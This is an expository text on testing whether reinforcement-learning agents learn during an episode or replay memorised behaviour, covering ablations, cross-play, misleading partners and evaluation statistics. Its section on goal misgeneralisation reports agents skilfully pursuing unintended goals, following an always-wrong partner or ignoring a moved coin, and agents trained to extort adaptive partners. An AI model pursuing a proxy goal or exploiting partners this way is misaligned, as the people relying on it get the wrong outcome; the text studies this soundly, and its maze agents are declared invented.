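To find out which parts of the method were necessary, Bhoopchand and colleagues removed them in turn. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds:

| Part removed | Training and test worlds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Simple, five spheres | No reward; avoided the spheres |
| Memory | Simple, five spheres | No reward |
| Attention loss | Simple, five spheres | No reward; treated the expert as background noise |
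| Expert dropout | Simple, five spheres | Followed the expert, but with a lower transmission score |
| Gradual widening of the ranges | Complex | Lower reward and a lower transmission score |
| All variation in the settings, with the hardest ones from the start | Complex | Hardly learnt |

The comparison without expert dropout is the most useful for distinguishing following from remembering. Both agents had a recurrent network, so both could have stored the order, but only the one that practised without the expert learnt to do so. According to the preprint, the agent trained without dropout earned more reward early in training, because the expert was always there to follow, and the transmission score was half as high without gradual widening.

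According to the preprint, earlier studies had the same gap. In 2017, Borsa and others trained agents that learnt to follow an expert through a grid of rooms. If the expert was missing from some training episodes, the agents also learnt to solve the maze alone. They did not learn to repeat a demonstration after the expert had left during the same episode. Removing the expert partway through an episode rewards agents for remembering the demonstration as well as for acting independently, while leaving it out of whole episodes rewards only independence.

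The result for the agent without memory is harder to interpret. An agent could follow a visible expert without remembering anything, yet this version earned nothing even with the expert beside it. To find out how much the finished agent relies on its memory, a tester would have to wipe that memory when the expert leaves.

### The social neuron and the goal neuron

Bhoopchand and colleagues also examined the 512 neurons in the agent's memory state. They recorded 200 episodes and trained a simple classifier to predict from the neurons' activity whether the expert was present. The classifier relied almost entirely on a few neurons, which the researchers call social neurons. When the expert disappeared, the activity of these neurons changed sharply in size or sign. An agent trained without the attention loss had no such neurons.

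To check the finding, the researchers replaced the activity of the social neurons with random values, and separately did the same to all the other neurons. The social neurons alone were enough for the classifier to predict reliably whether the expert was present. But both changes affected only the classifier's input, so the experiment does not show that the agent uses these neurons to choose its actions. The researchers also appear to have split individual steps at random between training and testing the classifier. Neighbouring steps from one episode could then fall into both sets and make the classifier look more accurate than it would be in a new episode.

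Another neuron became active whenever the agent entered a sphere and stayed active until the agent left. This goal neuron responded whether or not the expert was there, and even when the agent received no reward. In some of the episodes the preprint describes, its response was weaker when an expected reward did not come, which suggests that the neuron may reflect anticipation of reward.

Decoding whether the expert is present, or whether the agent is inside a sphere, helps little in telling learning from memorisation, because the agent can detect both from its current observation. It has to learn the order of the spheres during the episode. A more informative decoder would predict which sphere comes next, and in new tasks its accuracy should improve only as the expert reveals the order.

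### A single recorded human

The claim that the agent can learn from people is based on recordings of one person, a member of the research team who knew the correct order. This person played each probe task alone, and the researchers replayed the recorded path as the expert. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw statistical conclusions about people in general from these recordings.

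Replaying a recording gives every version of the agent the same demonstration, but it removes any interaction. The recorded human cannot wait for an agent that falls behind, and the researchers switched off collisions so that the agent could not push the human off course. A live person might slow down to help, take an unexpected detour, or lose track of the order. To make claims about human demonstrators, an evaluator would need to use several people from outside the team and report each person's results separately.

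### A path or an order

After the expert leaves, the agent may be repeating a path through certain places, or it may have remembered the order of the spheres. If the spheres stay where they are, both produce the same laps and reward. Bhoopchand and colleagues list this ambiguity as a limitation of their study. In a new task, either would count as test-time learning, since the agent could have learnt it only from the expert. But they would transfer differently. The researchers imagine a kitchen robot that adapts when someone moves the spoons, and a robot that had learnt only a path would go to the old drawer.

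The proposed remedy is to move the spheres when the expert leaves, while keeping the order the same. An agent that has learnt the order should go to the red sphere in its new place, then to the blue one, and so on, while one that has learnt a path should return to the old places.

The result is clearer if the spheres swap places, because if they move to empty ground, an agent that repeats its old path may run into a sphere by accident or turn towards the nearest one it detects. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E. The tester can rearrange the spheres so that the old path leads through A, C, E, B and D. Every move on that path then goes to a wrong sphere and loses a point, so a full lap scores minus five, while a lap in the correct order still scores plus five.

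An agent that fails this test might have learnt the order but become confused when the spheres suddenly changed places, because they never moved during a training episode. As a control, the tester can make the same change while the expert is still present and let the expert demonstrate the new path before leaving. If the agent then completes correct laps alone, the change itself did not disrupt it, and its earlier failure more likely means that it had learnt only a path.

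## Misleading partners and unfamiliar teammates

An agent that follows an expert to the right spheres has used information from the episode, but it may only be copying whoever is there. Copying the expert and seeking reward lead to the same spheres, so testing whether the agent also learns from its own rewards calls for a partner that goes the wrong way.

### An expert that is always wrong

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired Bhoopchand and colleagues' trained imitation agent with new partners. One moved at random, and another, the anti-expert, always went to a wrong sphere next. The partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers ran each pairing with 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres across with obstacles and five spheres.

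The agent kept following the anti-expert and lost points at one sphere after another. Shah and colleagues report that it did far worse than a random policy. Standing still or acting at random usually scores 0 or 1, presumably because a random policy seldom gets beyond its first sphere, which always earns a point. An agent that followed the anti-expert into 24 spheres would score 1 − 23 = −22. The agent was still skilled, since the paper's project page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, reports that it does about as well as the expert when paired with a real one.

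The agent receives its past reward as an observation, so it had the information it needed to stop following the anti-expert. The anti-expert's route may even reveal the correct order. Suppose that order is A, B, C, D, E and the anti-expert goes A, C, E, B, D. With each of the four moves, the agent loses a point and can infer that two spheres are not neighbours in the correct order. After the fourth move, only one order is possible, ignoring direction. An agent that learnt from its rewards could follow for one lap, fall to −3, and earn points from then on.

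The agent's route depended on its partner, as it did in the test with two equally good directions. But the anti-expert was present throughout, so this test does not show whether the agent remembered the wrong order or only followed its partner. Removing the anti-expert halfway through would distinguish the two. If the agent then continued in the wrong order alone, it would have learnt that order from the demonstration and ignored the penalties.

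### Goal misgeneralisation

Shah and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained with correct feedback keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. "Visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" both fit the agent's training experience, so nothing forced it to learn one rather than the other. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization* (2025) compares this with shortcut learning, but places the shortcut in the reward function, whereas a memorised route is a shortcut in the policy.

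An agent can also fail because it loses its skills. When Shah and colleagues flipped the imitation agent's observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that fails this way scores around 0, whereas one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can score well below 0.

Their definition requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the test. They provisionally count an ability as present if a little extra tuning would quickly bring it out. The abilities they list for the imitation agent are moving through the world and imitating another agent. Finding the order by trial and error is a further skill, and the agent's training had kept its tasks too hard to manage alone. Having no other strategy may be part of why it followed the anti-expert, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since the agent could have avoided most of the penalties by standing still.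 Testing it alone in the same worlds would help, because if it can find the order alone but still follows an anti-expert, it has the ability and does not use it.

In a simpler case, Shah and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs from left to right past obstacles and the coin is always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin in the middle, the agent typically ignored it and ran to the end. As a control, they then made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before. It had been picking up coins only when they happened to lie in its path.

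More variety in training solved the problem in CoinRun. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level collected it wherever it appeared in the test. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the imitation agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns when to copy. Shah and colleagues warn that developers will struggle to anticipate every kind of variety that matters.

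### A demonstrator that makes mistakes

Cook and colleagues trained agents with a demonstrator that was only partly reliable. It had access to the whole state of the task, but the researchers corrupted that information with noise, so it pursued the right goal with some errors. It also disappeared gradually. With $K$ attempts in an episode, numbered from $k = 0$, the agent could see the demonstrator at each step with probability

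$$p_k = 1 - \frac{k}{K-1}.$$

With four attempts, the probabilities are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An agent that only copies has nothing to copy on the last attempt, and an agent that copies everything repeats the demonstrator's errors.

In the test, the researchers froze the weights and removed the perfect information. The first generation of agents tried a new task. Each later generation had the same weights and an empty memory, but could watch agents from the generation before it. Any improvement across generations therefore had to come from what the agents found out and passed on during the test.

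One task was to guess a sequence of up to 24 digits, each with three possible values. A wrong guess ended the attempt. An agent working alone, even one that never forgot a digit or repeated a mistake, would know only about three digits on average after four attempts. Cook and colleagues' agents improved over generations and surpassed agents that had the same total experience in one continuous episode. They also did better than the noisy demonstrators they had trained with, so they were not just copying them.

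The demonstrator's accuracy in training had a large effect on how well agents performed. In the digit task, agents trained with very accurate demonstrators did worse, which Cook and colleagues attribute to the agents relying on the demonstrator so much that they didn't learn independently. Agents trained with very random demonstrators never learnt to use them. In a second task, the agents had to visit goals in a hidden order on a 7 × 7 grid, seeing only the nine cells in front of them. The best demonstrators for training in this task were still imperfect but more accurate than in the digit task, probably because finding and following another agent is harder to learn.

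On this grid, each generation's score usually dropped slightly on the last attempt or two, when the demonstrator was mostly or entirely absent, so the agents still relied on the demonstrator somewhat. The researchers also chose the best agent of each generation as the next demonstrator, so part of the gain came from this selection. Showing each generation a randomly chosen agent instead would measure how much of the gain the selection caused.

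Blind copying earns less reward when agents train with a noisy demonstrator, but they still have reason to place some trust in a demonstrator that is usually right. Whether these agents would stop following an anti-expert is a separate question that the same test would answer.

### Conventions that look like adaptation

Cooperative agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with a fixed training partner. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor. They get past each other if both step to their own left or both to their own right, and otherwise they collide. Any trained pair will settle on one side and pass smoothly every time. Both robots may be following a convention stored in their weights, even if they appear to be adjusting to each other.

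Testing each robot with partners from other training runs, known as cross-play, reveals the convention. If five of ten runs settle on left and five on right, each robot shares its convention with only four of the nine unfamiliar partners. It succeeds every time with its own partner but 44% of the time with the others. A robot that learnt its partner's side during the episode would collide at most once with each unfamiliar partner.

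Such tests often use Overcooked, a kitchen game that Carroll and others introduced in 2019. Two chefs in a small grid put onions in a pot, fetch plates and deliver soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. In the original version, each chef can see the whole kitchen.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents trained for the original game fail when they play with people. In the simplest kitchen, when a human player left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. Either chef can make the soup alone in this kitchen, so a convention about who does what would not easily explain the failure. The agents seemed not to know what to do in a kitchen that looked unfamiliar.

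### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar kitchens

Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and ten with extra starting positions to find out how much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar situations. They paired agents from different runs, saved every tenth state of the resulting games, and began later training episodes from those states. The agents still trained only in self-play, so they experienced situations that unfamiliar partners create without training with those partners.

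The scores below are averages over 500 episodes, with the agent's own training partner and with strangers:

| Kitchen | Ordinary: own partner, stranger | Added states: own partner, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259, 257 | 259, 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278, 278 | 277, 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214, 96 | 269, 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199, 138 | 200, 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163, 59 | 184, 140 |

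In the first two kitchens, playing with strangers barely changed even ordinary agents' scores. In Forced Coordination, training on the added states closed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states, but this is too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where gaps of 71 and 44 points remain. These may come from incompatible conventions or from states that the extra training still missed. However, the extra training doubled agents' scores with strangers in both kitchens, even though they had never practised with one, so a good cross-play score in Overcooked is weak evidence of learning about a partner.

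A tester can adapt this method to an agent whose training is finished. The tester saves the states in which the agent fails with an unfamiliar teammate, then places the agent in those states with its own training partner. If the agent fails there too, the unfamiliar state is enough to explain the failure.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which the partner matters more. In OvercookedV2, each chef sees only nearby cells, and the recipe varies. In some kitchens, only one chef can see the recipe, and the other must infer it from signals such as an ingredient placed on a counter. The signals have no fixed meaning, but both chefs find out whether each delivery was correct. With two recipes and two signals, one delivery would be enough to show what each signal means. Gessler and colleagues designed these kitchens so that no fixed policy could succeed with every partner. In other kitchens,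 which provide no such feedback, a chef can reveal the recipe by starting to cook it.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner, stranger | Added states: own partner, stranger | Varied partners: own partner, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals, simple | 145, −81 | 161, −55 | 35, 6 |
| Signals, wide | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 95, 23 |
| Cooking as a signal, simple | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 22, 1 |

The agents in the last column trained with a population of other agents and their earlier versions, a method called fictitious co-play. In the signal kitchens, only these agents earned positive scores with strangers, and those scores were low. The added states helped a great deal where cooking revealed the recipe, but little where agents had to agree on a signal.

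All the agents had a recurrent layer, so they could have stored what a signal meant. Self-play did not reward this, because the meaning never changed during training. Agents trained this way stalled or repeatedly delivered the wrong dish. The low scores with varied partners are harder to interpret, since the population was small and may not have contained enough different conventions to make learning them worthwhile.

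### Strangers in a familiar world

Melting Pot is a suite of simulated worlds for groups of agents. Developers train their agents in a world, and testers then mix those agents, in the same world, with a background population they have never met. The developers' agents are in the majority in resident mode and in the minority in visitor mode. An agent whose policy works only when everyone else uses it will do badly in visitor mode.

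The testers build the background agents by rewarding them for particular events and combining the resulting behaviours with short scripts. One such agent cleans a shared river only while other players are cleaning. Before using a candidate, the testers run it for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents to check that it behaves as intended.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that used four of these worlds and 51 held-out combinations of world and population. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier agents, some with hard-coded or rule-based entries. Because such programs can do well, a high score is not by itself evidence of a learnt ability to adapt, though the programs may still react to other players by rule.

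The contest's hold-out was also imperfect, because for ten days the teams received scores on 12 of the 51 combinations and could adjust their agents in response, and those 12 also counted in the final. A separate score for the other 39 would be better evidence of how well the agents work with unfamiliar teammates. Even that score could depend heavily on routes stored in the weights, because the physical world is the same as in training.

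### Inferring a partner's strategy

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn about a partner within an episode, although Jing and colleagues' flat curves in a cooking game might suggest otherwise. They used a much simpler game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

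Each episode lasted 100 rounds. Each scripted partner's strategy was a set of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew these at random and did not tell the agent which partner it had. An agent trained only with such partners quickly moved towards the best response to each of several test strategies within an episode.

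A partner that always cooperates and one that copies the agent's last move behave identically as long as the agent cooperates, so the agent has to defect once to tell them apart. It should then keep defecting against the first and return to cooperating with the second.

The test partners belonged to the same five-number family as the training partners, so adapting to them resembles searching for a hidden goal in a familiar room. A partner that defects every third round falls outside this family because its choice depends on a count of rounds, not only on the last outcome. Testing with such a partner would show whether the agent can learn a new kind of strategy.

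Weis and colleagues also trained agents that played half their episodes with scripted partners and half with other learning agents. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the scripted partners, or told each agent at the start whom it was facing, the agents learnt to defect. All of these results held across ten random seeds. The comparisons support the view that having to infer the partner's strategy changed what the agents learnt, but the improvement within an episode is more direct evidence of inference.

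An agent that adapts to its partner can also be exploited. When Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learnt to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new agent learnt to extort it, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms and taking the larger share of the reward. The frozen agent did badly because it responded to rewards that its opponent controlled, unlike the imitation agent, which did badly because it ignored its rewards. A misleading partner is therefore a useful test for both kinds of agent, but the tester has to decide what counts as a good response, because refusing to cooperate with an extorter may reduce the agent's reward in the short run.

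### Choosing the partners

No single partner covers these possibilities. A tester can start with partners close to those in training and move outwards:

| Partner | What success with it makes less likely |
|---|---|
| Same training method, new random seed | A convention shared with one training partner |
| Different training method | A convention that the agent's own method tends to produce |
| Scripted | Reliance on the habits of trained networks |
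| Misleading | Copying any partner, whatever the rewards |
| Human | Reliance on a machine's timing and consistency |
| Changes behaviour mid-episode | Identifying the partner once and never checking again |

Test partners need the same precautions as held-out mazes. The tester should hold out whole training methods, fix the list of partners before the first run, and report scores for each type of partner separately. Ten partners trained by one method may all follow the same convention, which makes them little more useful than one partner. It also helps to train a separate reference agent with each partner alone. If even the reference agent scores badly, the partner is impossible to work with, and the test agent's failure is weak evidence that it cannot learn.

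Results with scripted partners are the easiest to interpret, since the tester knows the best response to each partner. A misleading partner is most informative when matched with a helpful one that behaves identically at first, so that the agent has to use later evidence to tell them apart. As with human demonstrators, there should be several human partners, and they should play live.

Suppose the corridor partner changes mid-episode, stepping left at the first ten meetings and right from then on. A robot that expects the partner's most frequent side so far will collide ten times before its tally is even, while one that expects the partner to repeat its last move will collide once. But if the partner never changes its habit and only picks the other side at random one time in ten, the robot that follows the last move collides at 18% of meetings, and the one that keeps a tally at about 10%.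 The tester should include both a real change and occasional slips, because an agent that recovers quickly from the change may only be reacting to the last thing it saw.

### Policies that ignore the partner

A policy can do well with every partner on the list without learning anything about any of them. For example, in a kitchen where one chef can do everything, an agent that makes the soup by itself will succeed with any partner who stays out of its way.

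Gessler and colleagues built a small game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. The second player sees the bulb and has to name the animal. Ten pairs of players trained in self-play did well with their own partners but failed with strangers, because the second player in each pair had learnt only the bulbs its own partner used. A second player trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner, using the bulb without needing to learn anything about who was pressing the buttons.

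Before running a test, the designer can calculate how much there is to gain from knowing the partner. With $n$ partners, and $J(\pi, i)$ for the score of policy $\pi$ with partner $i$, it is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\pi} J(\pi, i) \;-\; \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\pi, i).$$

The first term is the average score of an agent that knows each partner in advance. The second is the best average score among policies that do not learn about the partner during the episode and so must treat all partners alike. In the button game $V$ is 0, so we cannot tell from an agent's score whether it learns about its partner. In the corridor, with half the partners on each side, an agent that knows its partner scores 100% and one that always picks the same side scores 50%, so $V$ is 50 percentage points.

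When $V$ is large enough, the most useful control is to change the partner between attempts. In one set of episodes, the agent keeps the same partner for five attempts. In another, it gets a new partner from the same pool on each attempt, with its memory carried over as usual. An agent that cooks alone might deliver eight soups on every attempt in both sets. An agent that learns who fetches the plates might deliver eight on the first attempt and twelve on the fifth if the partner stays the same, but only eight on the fifth if the partner changes each time. The four extra soups come from what it learnt about that partner, because it had the same practice in the kitchen in both sets.

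A quicker check is to hide the partner from the agent's view, as Shah and colleagues hid the coin. If the score does not change, the agent was not using what it saw of the partner. A lower score does not show that the agent remembers anything about its partner from one attempt to the next, because an agent that only steps aside to avoid collisions also needs to see its partner.

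## A full evaluation of three imaginary agents

Three developers each claim that their agent learns new mazes during the test, and each has a recording of the agent walking almost straight to a goal. The agents and all their results below are invented.

The first agent trained on 1,000 mazes that differ in colours and dead ends but nearly all share one solution, and the agent follows that route everywhere. The second trained on 1,000 mazes with different solutions and recognises those mazes. The third trained on several hundred thousand mazes and learns new ones. The tester knows none of this at the start.

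The tester takes 100 familiar mazes from each agent's own training set and uses the same 100 held-out mazes for all three. The goal is hidden, and the agent sees only the cells around it. An episode has five attempts from the same start, with frozen weights and a memory state that carries over. An attempt succeeds if the agent reaches the goal in at most twice the steps of the shortest path, which is difficult for an agent that still has to search. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each agent succeeded:

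| Test | Fixed route | Recogniser | Learner | Which agents it tells apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar mazes, fifth attempt | 96 | 94 | 90 | None |
| Familiar mazes, fifth attempt, memory wiped just before | 96 | 70 | 20 | Fixed route from the other two |
| Held-out mazes, first attempt | 4 | 9 | 18 | None; a baseline for later attempts |
| Held-out mazes, fifth attempt | 4 | 11 | 80 | Learner from the other two |
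| Held-out mazes, fifth attempt, memory wiped just before | 4 | 10 | 19 | None alone; links the learner's gain to its memory |
| Familiar mazes, fifth attempt after the goal moves | 3 | 8 | 84 | Learner from the other two |
| Held-out mazes, second attempt, after an unfamiliar demonstrator has shown the way once | 4 | 10 | 69 | Learner from the other two |

The learner has the lowest score of the three in familiar mazes, though the differences are small enough to be chance. In the same mazes after a memory wipe, the recogniser scores 70% and the learner 20%. This gap does not reliably distinguish them, because a recogniser that had to explore a maze at length before identifying it would also drop to 20%.

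The table leaves out a comparison needed to interpret the demonstrator's row. Without a demonstrator, the learner succeeds on 46% of second attempts in held-out mazes, so the demonstration adds 23 percentage points.

### The order of testing

The tester can do some checks before running the agent. If the software resets the agent's memory between attempts, the tester can reject any claim that the agent learns from earlier attempts. The tester should also check that none of the held-out mazes duplicate training mazes, since duplicates would waste all the later work.

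The next step is a pilot of 20 held-out mazes with five attempts in each. Suppose the fixed-route agent succeeds in one of the 20 on its fifth attempt and the recogniser in two. Their true success rates are then probably below 24% and 30%, far below what the developers' recordings show. Before stopping, the tester checks that both agents work in familiar mazes, which rules out a faulty connection to the test software. The tester also checks that a simple program with a perfect memory succeeds in the held-out mazes by the fifth attempt. If both checks pass, testing can stop, with the verdict that neither agent showed any useful learning in new mazes of this kind. Someone who needs to know which of the two has a fixed route can run the memory wipe in familiar mazes.

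The learner goes on to the full 100 mazes. The memory wipe takes little work if the tester saved the agent's state after the fourth attempt, because only the fifth has to be run again. If the learner had still scored 80% after the wipe, testing would stop there too, since the improvement would have come from something other than memory. Moving the goal takes more work, because the tester has to alter mazes and check them again for duplicates. Testing with unfamiliar demonstrators takes even more, and is necessary only if the claim includes learning from others. Retraining the agent from scratch usually takes the most work and matters when the claim is about the training method.

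Stopping a test as soon as the results look good increases the risk of accepting a false claim, although stopping early because an agent is doing badly cannot. A tester who applies an ordinary 5% significance test after every 20 mazes, up to 100, and stops at the first positive result will be wrong about 14% of the time when there is no real effect. Sequential tests correct for these repeated looks. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes one for robot policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods. Continuous scores can save even more trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that took 80 trials to establish from success or failure but 18 with a continuous score. For mazes, this score could be the path length relative to the shortest path, with failures counted at the time limit.

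### A mixed result

Real agents may not fit one column. Suppose a fourth agent succeeds on 75% of first attempts in familiar mazes and 95% of fifth attempts. In held-out mazes it succeeds on 18% of first attempts, 30% of fifth attempts and, when the tester extends the episode, 62% of twentieth attempts. This agent seems to recognise familiar mazes and learn new ones slowly.

The two sets of mazes need separate scores. If half of the test mazes had been familiar, the agent's average on the fifth attempt would have been about 63%, which doesn't describe its performance on either kind. This is a practical risk, since 15 of the 19 benchmark tasks with several layouts in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* mixed layouts from training with new ones.

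To check whether the slow improvement is recognition of partly familiar mazes, the tester should also sort the held-out mazes by their distance from the nearest training maze. The 30% on the fifth attempt might be an average of 60% in the nearest quarter of the mazes and 20% in the rest. Most of the early gain would then come from resemblance to training mazes, since 20% is hardly above the first-attempt score. If the gain is about the same at every distance, learning is the better explanation.

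A reasonable verdict is that this agent recognises its training mazes and can learn new mazes from the same generator, but needs around 20 attempts to succeed in most of them. That is good enough for a robot that will work in one building for a year, because 20 poor trips matter little over that time, but not for a robot that enters a different building every day.

### How many mazes

The learner succeeded in 80 of the 100 held-out mazes, with one fifth attempt in each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for a 95% interval around such a score:

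$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.08.$$

The true rate therefore probably lies between 72% and 88%. The formula assumes that the 100 results are independent draws from the mazes the claim is about. If the tester had run 10,000 episodes in a single maze, the same formula would give a margin of less than one percentage point either way, but only for that maze. For a claim about mazes in general, those episodes would count as one sample. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies the same rule to robots that handle unfamiliar objects, where the sample size is the number of objects.

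Repeating episodes in each maze helps only up to a point. Miller splits the variance of a test score into a part from the choice of items and a part from chance within each item. Repetition reduces only the second part. In his example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Running 100 such mazes endlessly would therefore be no more precise than running 300 of them once each.

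The five attempts in an episode share a maze and a memory, so the analysis cannot treat 500 attempts in 100 mazes as 500 independent results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) makes the same point about robots whose jobs depend on the state that earlier jobs left behind, and recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or allowing for the dependence. Ignoring the dependence can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

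The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. An agent that succeeds in ten mazes out of ten would get an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses for its ten-run experiments, gives 72% to 100% instead. It also gives the upper limits of 24% and 30% in the pilot above. For $k$ successes in $n$ mazes, with $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

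### Wiped and intact memory in the same mazes

Some mazes are harder than others for any agent, so if the tester wipes the memory in one set of mazes and leaves it intact in another, a difference in difficulty can hide or imitate the effect of memory. Running both conditions in the same mazes removes this problem, and the analysis should then use the difference within each maze.

The slow learner is a good example. On its fifth attempt it succeeds in 30 held-out mazes with its memory intact and in 20 after a wipe:

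| | Succeeds after wipe | Fails after wipe |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with memory intact | 18 | 12 |
| Fails with memory intact | 2 | 68 |

The 86 mazes with the same result in both conditions say nothing about which condition is better. The evidence comes from the other 14, and 12 of those favour the intact memory. Each maze contributes a difference $d_i$ of 1, 0 or −1, and the interval for the average difference is

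$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} = 0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{100}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.07.$$

Memory therefore adds between 3 and 17 points. If the tester had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of mazes, the range would have been −2 to 22 points, and the tester could not have ruled out that memory made no difference.

Pairing also reduces the number of mazes needed. Miller's formula gives roughly $7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d)/\delta^2$ mazes for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level. Detecting the slow learner's ten-point difference takes about 100 mazes with pairing and about 290 in each condition without it. *Physical AI* gives a similar figure for unpaired trials, about 356 per policy to tell a 60% success rate from 70%.

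A real comparison of this kind can easily be inconclusive. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), a frozen language model played the same 100 held-out games with its learnt memory and with a replacement for it. The model solved 12 games only with the learnt memory and nine only with the replacement. The formula above gives this difference of three percentage points an interval from about −6 to 12, which includes zero.

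Wang and colleagues accept a difference only if its interval excludes zero, it exceeds their preset margin, and it has the same sign in all three training runs. In ordinary MazeRunner attempts, *Memo* reached 86.3% of the goals, compared with 80.4% for their own design. *Memo* was ahead in every run, but the gap was smaller than their ten-point margin. They use "equivalent" only when the whole interval lies inside the margin. Without such a rule, it is easy to mistake an inconclusive result from too small a test for evidence that memory has no effect.

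### How many training runs

The interval of 72% to 88% applies to one trained agent. A claim that a training method produces learners covers all the agents the method could produce, so each training run counts as one data point, however many mazes the tester uses. Suppose the third developer trains four more agents in the same way, and the five score 80%, 85%, 83%, 78% and 34%. The average is 72%, and the usual interval for five results runs from about 45% to 99%. The method often works, but five runs are too few to estimate how often it fails.

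Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, wrote the best-known guidance for studies that can afford only three to ten training runs. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and then drew small samples from those runs to see how much published comparisons depended on luck. For the median score, the usual summary at the time, a reliable result took 50 to 100 runs. They recommend:

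- an interval for the overall score, computed by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the existing runs with replacement, recalculating the score, and repeating this thousands of times
- a performance profile, which is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each level
- the interquartile mean, which is the average after removing the top and bottom quarters of the scores
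- publication of the score from every run.

They also warn that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow, and that fixing the random seeds does not help, because it doesn't show whether the result would occur again with different seeds.

Two parts of this advice need changing for maze tests. Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately for each game, which suits a benchmark where every game has its own training runs. A maze agent is tested on all the mazes after a single training run, so a bad run lowers its score in all of them. The bootstrap should therefore draw whole training runs and mazes together, as Wang and colleagues do. The interquartile mean is also unsuitable for individual successes and failures. With 80 successes in 100 mazes, removing the top and bottom quarters leaves 50 successes, and the score becomes 100%.

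Even across training runs, the interquartile mean can hide the most important result. For the five agents above it is about 80%, because it drops the one that scored 34%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), a longer and newer guide, makes this objection. It describes an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of containing no such failure, and its interval will then be misleadingly narrow. For that algorithm, about 20 runs were enough to show the true variation and 30 to estimate the average. The guide recommends tolerance intervals, which estimate the range that covers, for example, 90% of the agents a method produces. Unlike a confidence interval, this range does not shrink to nothing as the number of runs grows.

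There is no standard number of training runs. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 as usual practice. In the tests of *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the interval around the mean score extended on average about 90% of the mean in each direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. Five runs are a sensible minimum for a claim about a maze-training method, and ten or more are better if any of the first five behaves differently from the rest. If the developer can do only one run, the claim should be about that agent alone.

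### What a report must disclose

Another team should be able to repeat the test, or at least see where it could have gone wrong. For that, it needs:

- The task generator, its version and settings, and the seeds for the training, development and test mazes. If the test mazes stay private, the tester can release a sample. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends a private held-out set alongside at least a partial public release.
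- The overlap check, including the rule for calling two mazes duplicates, the number removed, and the score of a program that only replays stored training routes.
- First-attempt scores beside later ones, for familiar and held-out mazes separately, with failures included and results for each maze.
- The controls, including exactly which parts of the memory the tester wiped, when, and to what starting value. The report should also say which comparisons were planned. *Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared the same weights with and without access to stored experience. That was its cleanest comparison, but because its registered plan had not made it a main one, the study labels it exploratory.
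- The origin of every co-player, including who built, trained or recorded it, by what method, and whether the agent met it or others like it in training.
- The number of training runs, the score of each one, including any that failed, and how the developers chose the agent that the tester received.
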